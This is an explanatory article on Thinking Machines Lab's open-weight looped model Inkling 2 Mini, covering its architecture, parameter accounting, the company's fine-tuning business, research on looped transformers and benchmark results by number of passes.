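# Inkling 2 Mini: Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight looped model for laptops

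## The release and the ideas needed to follow it

Inkling 2 Mini is a language model that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, released on 20 November 2026. It takes in text and images and produces text, and it needs about 20 GB of memory, so it can run on a well-equipped laptop. Its weights, the numbers that make up the model, are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence. Faisal (2026) notes in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* that this licence allows commercial use and modification without a separate agreement. The model is unusual in using looping, which means that each piece of text goes through the middle half of the model three times instead of once, as in most models.

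The lab intends the model mainly for programming, and also for long tasks that involve software tools. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, the download page of a widely used program for running models at home, lists coding, computer use, finance tasks and design work that depends on reading images. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a summary of the lab's documentation, adds chat and retrieval systems, which look up documents before they answer. Because the model can run locally, it suits teams that cannot or would rather not send their code to a cloud provider, and KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a German trade report, names them as an audience.

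On the same day, the lab also released TML-d24-varloop-research, a research model that lets an experimenter choose how many times text goes through the middle. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the lab used this variable-loop model for its experiments on overseeing looped models because it allows cleaner comparisons between different amounts of looping.

### How a model writes a line of code

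Suppose a programmer asks Inkling 2 Mini to finish a function that calculates the cost of an order, and the correct last line is `return price * quantity`. The model writes the line one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It might write `return`, then `price`, then the asterisk, then `quantity`. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the programmer's request and any other code they supplied. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives the limit for this text as a million tokens.

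The model uses arithmetic to select `quantity` after the asterisk, and a weight, or parameter, is one of the numbers in that arithmetic. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to make the right next token more likely. The weights stay fixed after training, and users download them as a file.

A release has open weights when anyone can download that file, even if the lab reveals little else. When the lab released its first model in July, the developer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that its model card (the fact sheet that comes with a model) was much shorter than those of other American labs, and he found "almost nothing of interest" in the account of the training data. Anyone with the weights can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it, but cannot check what data it was trained on.

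The weights are arranged in layers, which are successive stages of the calculation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer revises the list using information from earlier tokens. By the time the list for the asterisk leaves the last layer, it contains enough information about the function to make `quantity` a likely continuation. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers, and the middle 12 run three times.

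Inkling 2 Mini is also a Mixture-of-Experts model. Each Mixture-of-Experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. TrustList reports that the router picks 8 of 128. It might send the asterisk to one set of eight and `quantity` to another. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns these networks subjects and training alone determines which tokens each one receives.

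A model with this design has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the distinct weights that a single token uses. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion total parameters and, by the lab's count, 3.4 billion active ones. The total largely determines how much memory a machine needs, because the next token may use any of the experts. The active count has more to do with how much computation each token takes.

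Looping complicates the active parameter count of 3.4 billion. A token that goes through the same layers three times uses the same weights three times, so the lab also reports 5.4 billion weight activations per token, which counts the looped weights once for each pass. Ollama lists the model as having 5.4 billion active parameters, while Hugging Face lists 3 billion for the same file. Thinking Machines Lab itself puts 5.4 in the "activated" row when it compares the model with its rivals. The 5.4 billion figure reflects how much computing the model does, which 3.4 billion understates, but not how much the model stores.

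Before it writes the line of code, the model can write out some reasoning in words, called its chain of thought. For the order function, it might write that the price could arrive as text, that multiplying text would give nonsense, and that the price has to be converted first. Writing this out takes tokens, and therefore time, but it often improves the answer and gives people something to read if they want to know what the model is doing. Looping adds extra passes that let the model reason for longer "without writing its reasoning down", in the lab's words.

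An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act and see the results. An agent asked to repair the order function would open the file, write the line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. The model only writes tokens, and the program treats some of them as commands and carries them out. Ollama's page gives commands for connecting Inkling 2 Mini to several such programs, including Claude Code and OpenCode.

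Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A shop that stores prices in whole cents could fine-tune the model on its own code until the model wrote `return price_cents * quantity` without being told to use cents. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights or a small addition to the old one, so the change lasts across conversations, while an instruction typed into a request has to be repeated every time.

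### From Inkling to Inkling 2 Mini

The lab released four models in a little over four months. The last column gives memory for the lab's most compact versions of the models, which store most weights in about 4 bits each.

| Model | Date (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory, 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 600 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 180 GB |
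| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | 393 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 20 GB |

The memory figures for the two July models are what a working installation needs. Those for the two November models are roughly the size of the weights alone, so a user needs some more memory for the text in progress. The differences between the models are far too large for this inconsistency to matter.

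Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, its first model, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, the same as for the Mini. The lab built Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the last phase of training used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Running Inkling at full precision takes a rack of machines, because it needs about 2 TB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports.

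In the lab's naming, "Small" means small compared with that. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 600 GB of GPU memory for the full-precision version of Inkling-Small, or four of Nvidia's B300 processors or eight of the older H200. Even the 4-bit version needs a whole B300, which is a data-centre processor. The name doesn't refer to a fixed size across generations either, since Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many total parameters as Inkling-Small.

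Inkling 2 Small was the first model of the second generation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that customers could at first use it only through the company's own service, while outside testers checked its safety before the weights went public. Faisal writes that it "needs data-centre hardware", which is fair for almost everyone, though a few enthusiasts run it at home. By 24 November, RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, which collects speeds people have measured on their own equipment, had results from an Apple M3 Ultra desktop and from a linked pair of DGX Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers. The two Sparks have 256 GB of memory between them, less than the 393 GB of the official weights, so their owner must have compressed the model further. They produced about 25 tokens a second.

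Inkling 2 Mini is therefore the first of the four models that someone with a good laptop can run. It has about a thirty-seventh as many weights as the first Inkling, but uses about a twelfth as many on each token. That is roughly 13 per cent of its weights, before any looping, compared with roughly 4 per cent for the first Inkling. The lab reduced the number of weights stored much more than the work done per token, and looping widens that difference. Unlike both July models, the Mini does not accept audio.

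### The free weights and the paid service

Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before founding Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined her, as did former employees of Google, Meta, Mistral and Character AI, according to Crouse in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. Investors put $2 billion into the company that year, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released anything.

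The lab's first product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning models. Training a large model means spreading the work over many GPUs and keeping it going when one of them fails, which is difficult and has little to do with what the customer wants the model to learn. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that the customer chooses a model and writes the training procedure as if for a single machine, while Tinker handles the scheduling and the crashes. To keep each job manageable, Tinker uses Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a much smaller set of new ones added on top, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. The lab's own research found that LoRA, with the right settings, can match full retraining when the customer's dataset is small or medium-sized.

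At launch, Tinker was free, had a waiting list, and offered only other companies' open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3. The company opened it to everyone in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected at the time that new investment would lead to more products, since investors would want revenue.

Tinker now charges by use, both for training and for the tokens that a model reads and writes on the company's machines. Free weights are a way to attract customers, because a developer who has tried a model for free may come to Tinker to adapt it. But Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile of the business, points out that a download earns no hosting revenue by itself. A customer can also fine-tune a model on Tinker and then take the result elsewhere. When the lab introduced Inkling 2 Small, it said that customers could download their own fine-tuned versions once the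 weights were public.

A company that sells fine-tuning does not need its model to rank first on general tests if the model is a good starting point. This explains why Thinking Machines Lab presented its first model modestly. "Inkling is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed," the lab wrote in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026). It recommended the model as a good base for customisation because Inkling handles several kinds of input, reasons without using too many tokens and is available on Tinker. As a demonstration, the lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e", a rule that instructions alone could not reliably enforce. Inkling wrote the training examples and the test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights.

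The worked example about the letter "e" is a neat demonstration of the machinery, but it is little evidence of whether a bank or a hospital would gain from doing the same. Axios describes the strategy as a bet that businesses care less about having the cleverest general model than about having one they can make their own, and whether customers pay for it will eventually show if the bet was right. A company that fine-tunes open weights on its private data can run the result wherever it likes and doesn't have to pay a closed lab for every token. But general models keep improving, and a customer who spends months adapting a weaker one may find that a larger lab's next release does the job with no adaptation.

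Investors seem willing to wait for the answer. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the previous year's. Later reporting, described in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), put the amount to be raised at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from the chip maker Nvidia. But Nvidia also supplies the lab. It had already invested in the lab in March, as part of a partnership under which the lab is to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Some of any new investment would presumably return to Nvidia as chip orders, so the valuation is weaker evidence of demand for customised models than it looks.

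Inkling 2 Mini is an odd fit for this business, because customers who can run a model on a laptop have less reason than anyone to pay to run it on Tinker, where the lab also offers it. They have more reason to pay for fine-tuning, since training takes much more memory than running the model, and a machine that can barely run the Mini usually can't retrain it.

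## How the looped middle layers work

Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and the two middle blocks run three times, as Constantin reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026). All three passes use the same weights, so the model stores 24 layers but performs 48 layer computations per token (6 + 3 × 12 + 6).

### One token's route through the model

In the earlier example, `return price * quantity`, the model has just written the asterisk and has to predict what follows. It first looks up the list of numbers for an asterisk. This list is the same whether the asterisk means multiplication or marks a footnote, so the layers have to add everything specific to this function.

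Each layer does that in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the name `price` and the inputs at the top of the function. Then the router picks experts to process the list, and the layer adds their combined output to it. Both steps add to the list without erasing it, so information from an early layer survives unless a later layer cancels it out.

After six layers, the list enters the loop. Layers 7 to 18 revise it in turn, and the output of layer 18 then goes back into layer 7. On the second pass, layer 7 works on a list that already contains the results of layers 8 to 18. In an ordinary model, layer 7 runs only once, before those results exist. The third pass works the same way, and then the list moves on to the last six layers. The model uses the final version to give every possible next token a probability. *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers*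 (Aleinikov, 2026) numbers the looped layers 6 to 17, because programmers usually count from zero.

In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
function apply(layer, x):
    x = x + attention of layer on x and the earlier tokens
    chosen = the 8 of 128 experts that the router scores highest for x
    x = x + weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs for x
    return x

x = list of numbers for the newest token

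for layer in 1 to 6:         x = apply(layer, x)

repeat 3 times:
    for layer in 7 to 18:    x = apply(layer, x)

for layer in 19 to 24:       x = apply(layer, x)

choose the next token using x
```

The two middle blocks loop together. If the blocks are labeled A, B, C and D, they run in the order A, B, C, B, C, B, C, D.

Real layers have more parts than this. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the layers of the first Inkling also have four small operations that mix each token with the three before it. Most of its layers can use only the last 512 tokens, but one in every six can use the whole text. If the Mini keeps this pattern, each of its blocks contains one such layer, and looping sends each token through a whole-text layer eight times instead of four.

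In the pseudocode, a token can go to different experts on different passes. The router scores the experts from the list, which has changed by the time the token returns to the same layer. For the asterisk, layer 7 might pick one set of eight on the first pass and a partly different set on the second. This happens by default, but a designer could keep the first choice for all three passes, which would let the computer reuse weights it had just fetched. TrustList's summary of the model card doesn't include which option the lab chose, but anyone who has downloaded the model can find out by recording the router's choices on each pass.

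### Why "active" can mean 3.1, 3.4 or 5.4 billion

According to TrustList, the lab puts the cost of each extra pass at about one billion parameters. The first pass is already part of the 3.4 billion active parameters, so three passes come to 3.4 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.4 billion weight activations per token. The same sum can be set out by parts of the model:

| Part of the model | Weights used per run (billions) | Runs per token | Weight activations (billions) |
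|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 12 layers | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Total | 3.4 | | 5.4 |

"Everything else" is large because it includes more than the 12 outer layers. If those layers are about the same size as the middle ones, they account for 1.0 billion of its weights. The remaining 1.4 billion would belong to parts outside the layers, such as the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. This would explain why looping doubles the layer applications but raises the weight activations by only 59 per cent.

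The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that the model uses 3.1 billion unique weights for a text token. The lab's figure is 3.4 billion, probably because it includes the part of the model that processes images, which isn't used for text tokens. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of models, lists the image part as a separate 639 MB file in its *Inkling 2 Mini - Run Locally Guide*. At two bytes per weight, that is about 0.3 billion weights, which matches the difference between the two figures.

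Artificial Analysis also uses 5.4 billion as the active count with all three passes included. If the image part accounts for the gap, the correct count for a text token would be closer to 5.1 billion. The difference is too small to change any comparison with other models, and some of it could be due to rounding, since the lab's figure is "about" one billion per pass.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a token goes to the same experts on every pass. If it does, it uses 3.4 billion distinct weights. If the router chooses again each time, the token uses additional experts on the second and third passes, and the number of distinct weights is between 3.4 and 5.4 billion. The total of 5.4 billion is the same either way.

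Only the middle layers repeat, and they account for less than a third of the 3.4 billion active weights. Aleinikov describes the 3.4 billion as the active weights "per pass", which could lead a reader to multiply by three and wrongly get 10.2 billion.

### Why repetition helps with reasoning but not with facts

Suppose the order function contains the lines `n = quantity`, `m = n` and `k = m`, and the model has to determine what `k` holds. It has to trace `k` to `m`, then `m` to `n`, then `n` to `quantity`. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps have to happen in sequence. Layers also run in sequence, and the number of layer applications limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces a token. Looping raises the number of layer applications from 24 to 48.

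Reusing the same weights suits this kind of problem because each step is the same operation on a different name. An ordinary model would need to learn in several separate layers how to look up a name, while a looped model can learn it once and apply it again on the next pass.

A model can also get more steps by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "`k` is the same as `m`", those words go back in at the first layer, and the model continues from there. But a written token carries far less information than the full list of numbers that goes from one pass to the next. People can't read that list, which is why looping has become a concern for those who monitor models.

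*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that loops can carry out steps in order. The researchers trained looped models to simulate a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time, where each new state depends on the one before. The models computed one step of the machine per loop, in order. To check this, the researchers replaced the list of numbers for step *k* after loop *k* with the corresponding list from a different input. Every later step then followed the other input exactly, in all 237 pairs they tried in each of ten models.

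That task has a built-in sequence of correct steps, and one loop is enough for each step. Inkling 2 Mini was trained on far messier material, and each of its passes contains 12 different layers, so its passes are unlikely to match steps of reasoning so closely. The best evidence that repetition helps the lab's own models is that the variable-loop model did better on a test of serial reasoning as the number of passes rose.

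Extra passes through the looped layers don't add facts to the model. It can recall the name of a function in an obscure software library only if training stored that name in the weights, and a second pass uses the same weights. Thinking Machines Lab writes that knowledge is "mostly a function of total parameter count", and the Mini scores about as well as other models of its size on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy. Extra passes could still help a model combine two facts it already has, because combining them takes multiple steps.

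Looping gives the model the extra steps that a model with more parameters would have, but not the extra knowledge. Hugging Face's description of looping as a trick that makes the model "work like it had more parameters" is therefore only partly true.

### The savings compared with an ordinary model

An ordinary model must store 48 layers to apply 48. If all the Mini's layers are about the same size, storing 24 more would add around 25 billion parameters, for a total of about 51 billion. The download would roughly double, and the model would no longer fit on many of the laptops that can run it now. The work per token would be the same because, as Aleinikov says, looping saves memory for the weights but not computation.

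The 51-billion-parameter model would also store more knowledge, so looping provides the depth of a larger model but not its knowledge. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a programming model, which can look things up in the code or search the web.

The lab instead compared the model with a version that had no loops. Constantin reports that this version cost 7.5 per cent less to train but needed 140 per cent more compute at run time to match the looped one. The lab trains the model only once, while users spend electricity and time whenever they run it, so on these figures looping is clearly worth it.

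The comparison matched the two versions on performance, but Constantin does not say on which tests, or whether they had the same number of weights and learned from the same amount of text. The figures suggest that the versions differed in more than looping. If the unlooped version had been the same 24 layers with one pass through each, every token would have taken 3.4 billion weight activations instead of 5.4 billion. Training on the same text would then have taken about 37 per cent less compute, not 7.5 per cent.

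The saving may be this small because the lab switched the loop on only late in training, so the two versions were trained the same way for most of the process. If the loop was on for about a seventh of the training text, the saving would be roughly 7.5 per cent. The lab may also have given the unlooped version more text or more weights to make the comparison fairer.

The run-time figure depends on the same missing details. An unlooped version with the same weights does less work per token, so it would have to write about 3.8 times as many tokens to use 140 per cent more compute. This is possible, since models often improve when they reason for longer. A larger unlooped version would need fewer extra tokens. Until the lab's set-up is clear, the 140 per cent figure is good evidence that looping saved compute in the lab's tests, but not a reliable estimate for other models or tasks.

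Outside research supports the general finding on a smaller scale. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) compares a modified looped design with OLMo 3, an ordinary model design, after training both on 400 billion tokens. In one comparison, which used a Mixture-of-Experts model with 3 billion parameters, the looped design scored 2.1 percentage points higher on average over ten tasks. A looped model with about 113 million parameters also ran as fast as its unlooped counterpart, with each taking about one second in the test. But these looped models have added components that control what passes from one loop to the next, so the results do not show that plain repetition would work as well.

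### Earlier looped models

Looping is almost as old as the transformer, the network type used in nearly all current language models. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) traces it to Dehghani and colleagues, whose 2018 Universal Transformer applied the same set of weights repeatedly. For years afterwards, most labs preferred to add more layers.

Interest returned in 2025 with Huginn, a research model with the same general design as Inkling 2 Mini. Its first layers, the prelude, turn the text into an internal form. The middle layers, the core, then run repeatedly, and the final layers, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. Separating the core makes sense because repeated layers have to accept their own kind of output as input, while the conversions into and out of the internal form need to happen only once.

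Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could choose how many to run. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) uses the same method, drawing a new number of passes for each training step from a distribution with an average of 4, 8 or 32 and building up to the higher numbers gradually. Inkling 2 Mini always makes three passes, but the variable-loop model gives researchers a similar choice of how many to run.

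Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeats the whole stack of layers instead of only the middle. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, it converts the text into numbers once, runs them through all the layers *t* times, then converts the result back into text once. Ouro also learns how many runs to use, so it can stop sooner on easy tokens. The Mini always makes three passes, even for a token as easy as a closing bracket.

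Other researchers have converted ordinary models that were already trained into looped ones, which avoids training from scratch. *Hyperloop Transformers* also mentions a 2026 analysis that found the list of numbers follows a cyclic path in the loop. It goes through a similar series of changes on each pass instead of moving directly toward an answer.

Other public models already used looping when the Mini came out. A survey by Raschka, published in Chinese by 华尔街见闻 as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, includes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight looped model from earlier in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. The Mini is the first looped model Thinking Machines Lab has released, and the lab describes it and the variable-loop model as "some of the first" that researchers can examine.

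### Later passes can spoil a correct result

More passes do not always help. In the plain form of looping, each pass receives only the output of the previous pass. If the second pass reaches the right answer and the third pass damages it, the model has no copy of the second pass's output.

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call this "latent overthinking" in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They studied TRM, a looped model with only 7 million parameters, on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The share of puzzles it solved peaked at 62.2 per cent after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1 per cent after 1,872. In the second half of the run, a fifth of the cells that TRM had filled in correctly became wrong at least once. Of the puzzles it had solved, TRM no longer had the right solution to 19.7 per cent 36 rounds after first solving them.

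Their remedy, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of all the passes so far and mixes each new output into it:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*ₜ(*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *z*ₜ is the output of the latest pass, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old summary, and *h*ₜ is the new summary, which goes into the next pass. The number *γ*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new output goes into the new summary. A value of 1 would replace the old summary, as in plain looping, and a value near 0 would leave it almost unchanged. The model learns to give each output a score, and *γ*ₜ depends on how that score compares with the accumulated scores of earlier outputs, with older ones counting for less. In the same test, InfiLoop solved 90.9 per cent of the puzzles after 1,872 layer applications, and all of those solutions were still correct 36 rounds later.

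*Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a cause for the damage. When the list for a token is already right, the looped layers should leave it unchanged, but every layer makes small errors, and the list stays intact only if none of the layers changes it. The paper adds a small three-layer network between passes to correct the change made by the previous pass. This worked slightly better than retraining all the layers with LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Tinker uses, and needed far fewer new weights.

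Another approach is to give layers direct access to the results of all earlier passes, so that a good result is still available after a bad pass. But in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026), models with this access learned to skip passes. The route through every loop carried 33.7 per cent of the weight with three loops and only 0.05 per cent with seven, so the later loops added computation but very little useful depth.

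The training method also affects whether a looped model keeps its answer when it runs for extra loops. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, models that had learned to answer after 32 loops were always right at that point, but only 22 per cent of their answers were still right after 64. The researchers had graded these models only on the last position in each sequence. When they graded a randomly chosen position instead, the models kept 99.8 per cent of their answers. Varying the number of loops during training also helped.

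These problems are less of a threat to Inkling 2 Mini than they may sound, because it stops after three passes. The Sudoku model kept improving until it had applied nearly ten times as many layers as the Mini does, and the other models lost their answers when they ran for twice as long as in training. In the lab's test of serial reasoning, the variable-loop model also kept improving up to ten passes, twice the number it was trained with. But that test covers only one kind of task, and an average score can rise even while later passes make some correct answers wrong.

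### Each pass makes training more expensive

During training, a computer works backwards from the model's errors through every layer application to calculate how much each weight contributed to them, then adjusts the weights. A looped layer is applied three times, so the computer normally has to keep the intermediate results from all three passes. Ma (2026) points out in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that every pass also adds to the computation needed for processing a prompt, generating a reply and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores.

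Ma's solution relies on fixed points, where another pass would leave the list of numbers unchanged. If the loop gets close to one, the route it took matters little, so training can work backwards through just the last part of the loop. In Ma's experiments, this also made reinforcement-learning updates twice as fast, compared with working backwards through the whole process. A separate model, trained to imitate the looped one, read prompts up to 1.79 times as fast. The largest model in these experiments had 1.6 billion parameters. It's unclear how much the Mini could gain, because three passes may not be enough to get near a fixed point.

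The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Varying the number of passes helps a model keep its answers, but Ma found that Huginn's very wide range gives the model too little practice at the number people will use. Ma's alternative uses the model's prediction errors to guide how often each number comes up. Working backwards through only part of the loop takes less computation, but *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* found that it did nothing to stop models from losing correct answers.

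A lab planning to release a model with exactly three passes can avoid some of these choices by training mainly with three. Inkling 2 Mini also keeps half of its layers outside the loop, so an extra pass takes much less computation than another run through the whole model. These are the only protections clear from its basic design. TrustList's summary of the model card mentions shared weights and three passes, but not a running summary, a correcting network between passes or a method for reducing the computation needed for training.

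Anyone can check the downloaded file for a correcting network or a learned running summary, because either would have its own weights. But the file doesn't record how many passes the lab used at each stage of training, or how far back through the loop it propagated gradients, so only the lab can supply those details.

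## What changes when the number of passes changes

Researchers can change the number of passes in the variable-loop model without changing its weights, so differences in size, data and training don't obscure the effect of looping. Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the specifications, lists the same size and layer plan for this model as for the Mini. The lab trained the variable-loop model with up to five passes.

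One pass takes 3.4 billion weight activations per token, three take 5.4 billion, and five take 7.4 billion. The model also has a setting for reasoning effort, which usually controls how much a model writes before it answers, so an experimenter can vary the hidden and the written reasoning independently. The lab released the model for research, and running it doesn't require a research laboratory's equipment, because the software group ggml-org has published a compressed copy that runs in 24 GB of graphics memory.

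### Most of the gain comes by the third pass

Local Model Watch reproduces scores from the lab's model card. All are percentages, and the last column gives the scores of Inkling 2 Mini with its usual three passes.

| Test | Kind of task | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 0.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 (Hard) | Coding | 39.7 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
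| SWE-bench Multilingual | Coding | 40.8 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 29.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| MCP Atlas | Tool use | 70.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| JobBench | Knowledge work | 22.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Knowledge work | 25.7 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 36.7 |
| GDP.pdf | Vision | 4.6 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
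| PerceptionBench | Vision | 45.5 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 57.5 |
| MMMU Pro | Vision | 63.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | Vision | 86.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

The variable-loop model averages 40.5 per cent across the twelve tests with one pass, 63.3 per cent with three and 64.0 per cent with five. About 97 per cent of the improvement from one pass to five therefore comes by the third. The tests differ so much that the average is a poor measure of the model's overall ability, but it is useful for comparing numbers of passes.

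BrowseComp is the main exception, gaining another 5.3 points between three passes and five, while MMMU Pro gains 1.8. Three scores fall slightly, but probably only from noise. For example, the hard set of SWE-bench Pro has only 51 tasks, so a half-point drop is about a quarter of one task, averaged over repeated runs. The two extra passes require 37 per cent more weight activations per token but raise the average score by less than a point, which is a good reason for the Mini to stop at three.

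The table omits the second pass, but results from other looped models suggest that it brings most of the improvement from extra passes. In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia tested a looped model with 4 billion parameters. Two passes gave 79 per cent of the improvement between one pass and four, and three passes gave 96 per cent. ByteDance's Ouro follows a similar pattern. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that the smaller Ouro model scores 41.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with one pass, then 60.4, 66.7 and 67.5 per cent with two, three and four.

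Adding many more passes changes almost nothing. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes the training of a model similar to Ouro, loops five to eight changed the loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.01 or less. A change of 0.01 alters the probability of the correct token by about one per cent. The researchers chose four loops.

The returns shrink because each pass refines a prediction the model has already started to form. If a looped model stops early and sends the list of numbers straight to its output, it still produces a prediction for the next token, but a worse one. In the order function, `quantity` might have a probability of 40 per cent after the first pass and 80 per cent after the third, so a fourth pass would have little left to correct.

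Apple's *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) uses these early predictions to improve the final one. Its method compares the final prediction with one from an earlier pass and favours the tokens that gained the most between them, assuming that the extra computation was moving the prediction in the right direction. Without any training, it raised the larger Ouro reasoning model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 61.9 to 73.3 per cent. With half the usual number of loops, models using the method matched or beat their ordinary full-depth scores. If the method also works on the variable-loop model, it would provide some of the benefit of the later passes with less computation.

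### Reasoning improves but factual recall does not

The lab also ran the variable-loop model on tests chosen to separate working something out from remembering it. It reports that more passes improved the model's scores on two long-context tests: GraphWalks BFS, which involves following links through a network described in the prompt, and MRCR v2, which involves finding one passage among many similar ones. More passes did not improve scores on AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA Verified, which ask factual questions, or on SimpleVQA and WorldVQA, which ask for facts about pictures.

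The prompts in the long-context tests contain all the necessary information, and the difficulty is in using it. Following links through a network is the same kind of problem as tracing `k` to `m` to `n` in the order function. On each pass, the looped layers can search the prompt again, using what the previous pass found.

Answers to factual questions depend instead on what training stored in the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, with some estimates as high as 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, the Mini and the variable-loop model, which each have 26.4 billion parameters, could each store at most 53 billion bits, or 6.6 GB. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of passes. Controlled experiments in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also found about 2 bits per parameter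 for both looped and unlooped models, although the looped ones were much better at combining facts.

The model must store less than 6.6 GB of facts, because it also needs weights for grammar and for procedures such as reading code. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats facts and procedures as separate shares of the parameters, and more efficient procedures leave more room for facts. Looping could therefore make room for more facts by letting several passes share one procedure, but the Mini's ordinary factual score suggests that any such benefit is small.

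More passes could also give a Mixture-of-Experts model access to more knowledge. If the router chooses again on every pass, a newly chosen expert might hold a missing fact. The flat factual scores suggest that this rarely helps. Ladhak and colleagues found related evidence in a looped model close to the Mini's size, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. When they made every later loop reuse the experts chosen on the first loop, accuracy didn't measurably change.

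The 12 looped layers contain about half of all the experts and presumably store facts as the 12 outer layers do, so facts and reasoning need not be divided between the two groups. The number of passes changes how many times the model uses the looped weights but not what they contain, and a single use is often enough for recall.

The Ouro results complicate this. MMLU is usually considered a test of knowledge, yet Ouro's score rose from 41.2 to 67.5 per cent as the number of passes went from one to four. This is partly because many MMLU questions require some reasoning, and choosing between four options can depend on combining several facts. But Ouro may also do badly at everything after one pass, because its training prepared it for four. This second explanation matters a lot when interpreting the variable-loop model's one-pass scores.

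### Why the one-pass scores make looping look too good

On DeepSWE, the variable-loop model scores 0.7 per cent with one pass and 47.4 per cent with three. This 46.7-point difference probably overstates the benefit of looping, because an ordinary model of the same size would be likely to score higher than the variable-loop model does with one pass. The ordinary model is trained to produce each token in 24 layer applications, while the variable-loop model is trained to spread its work over as many as 72 and the one-pass test stops it after 24.

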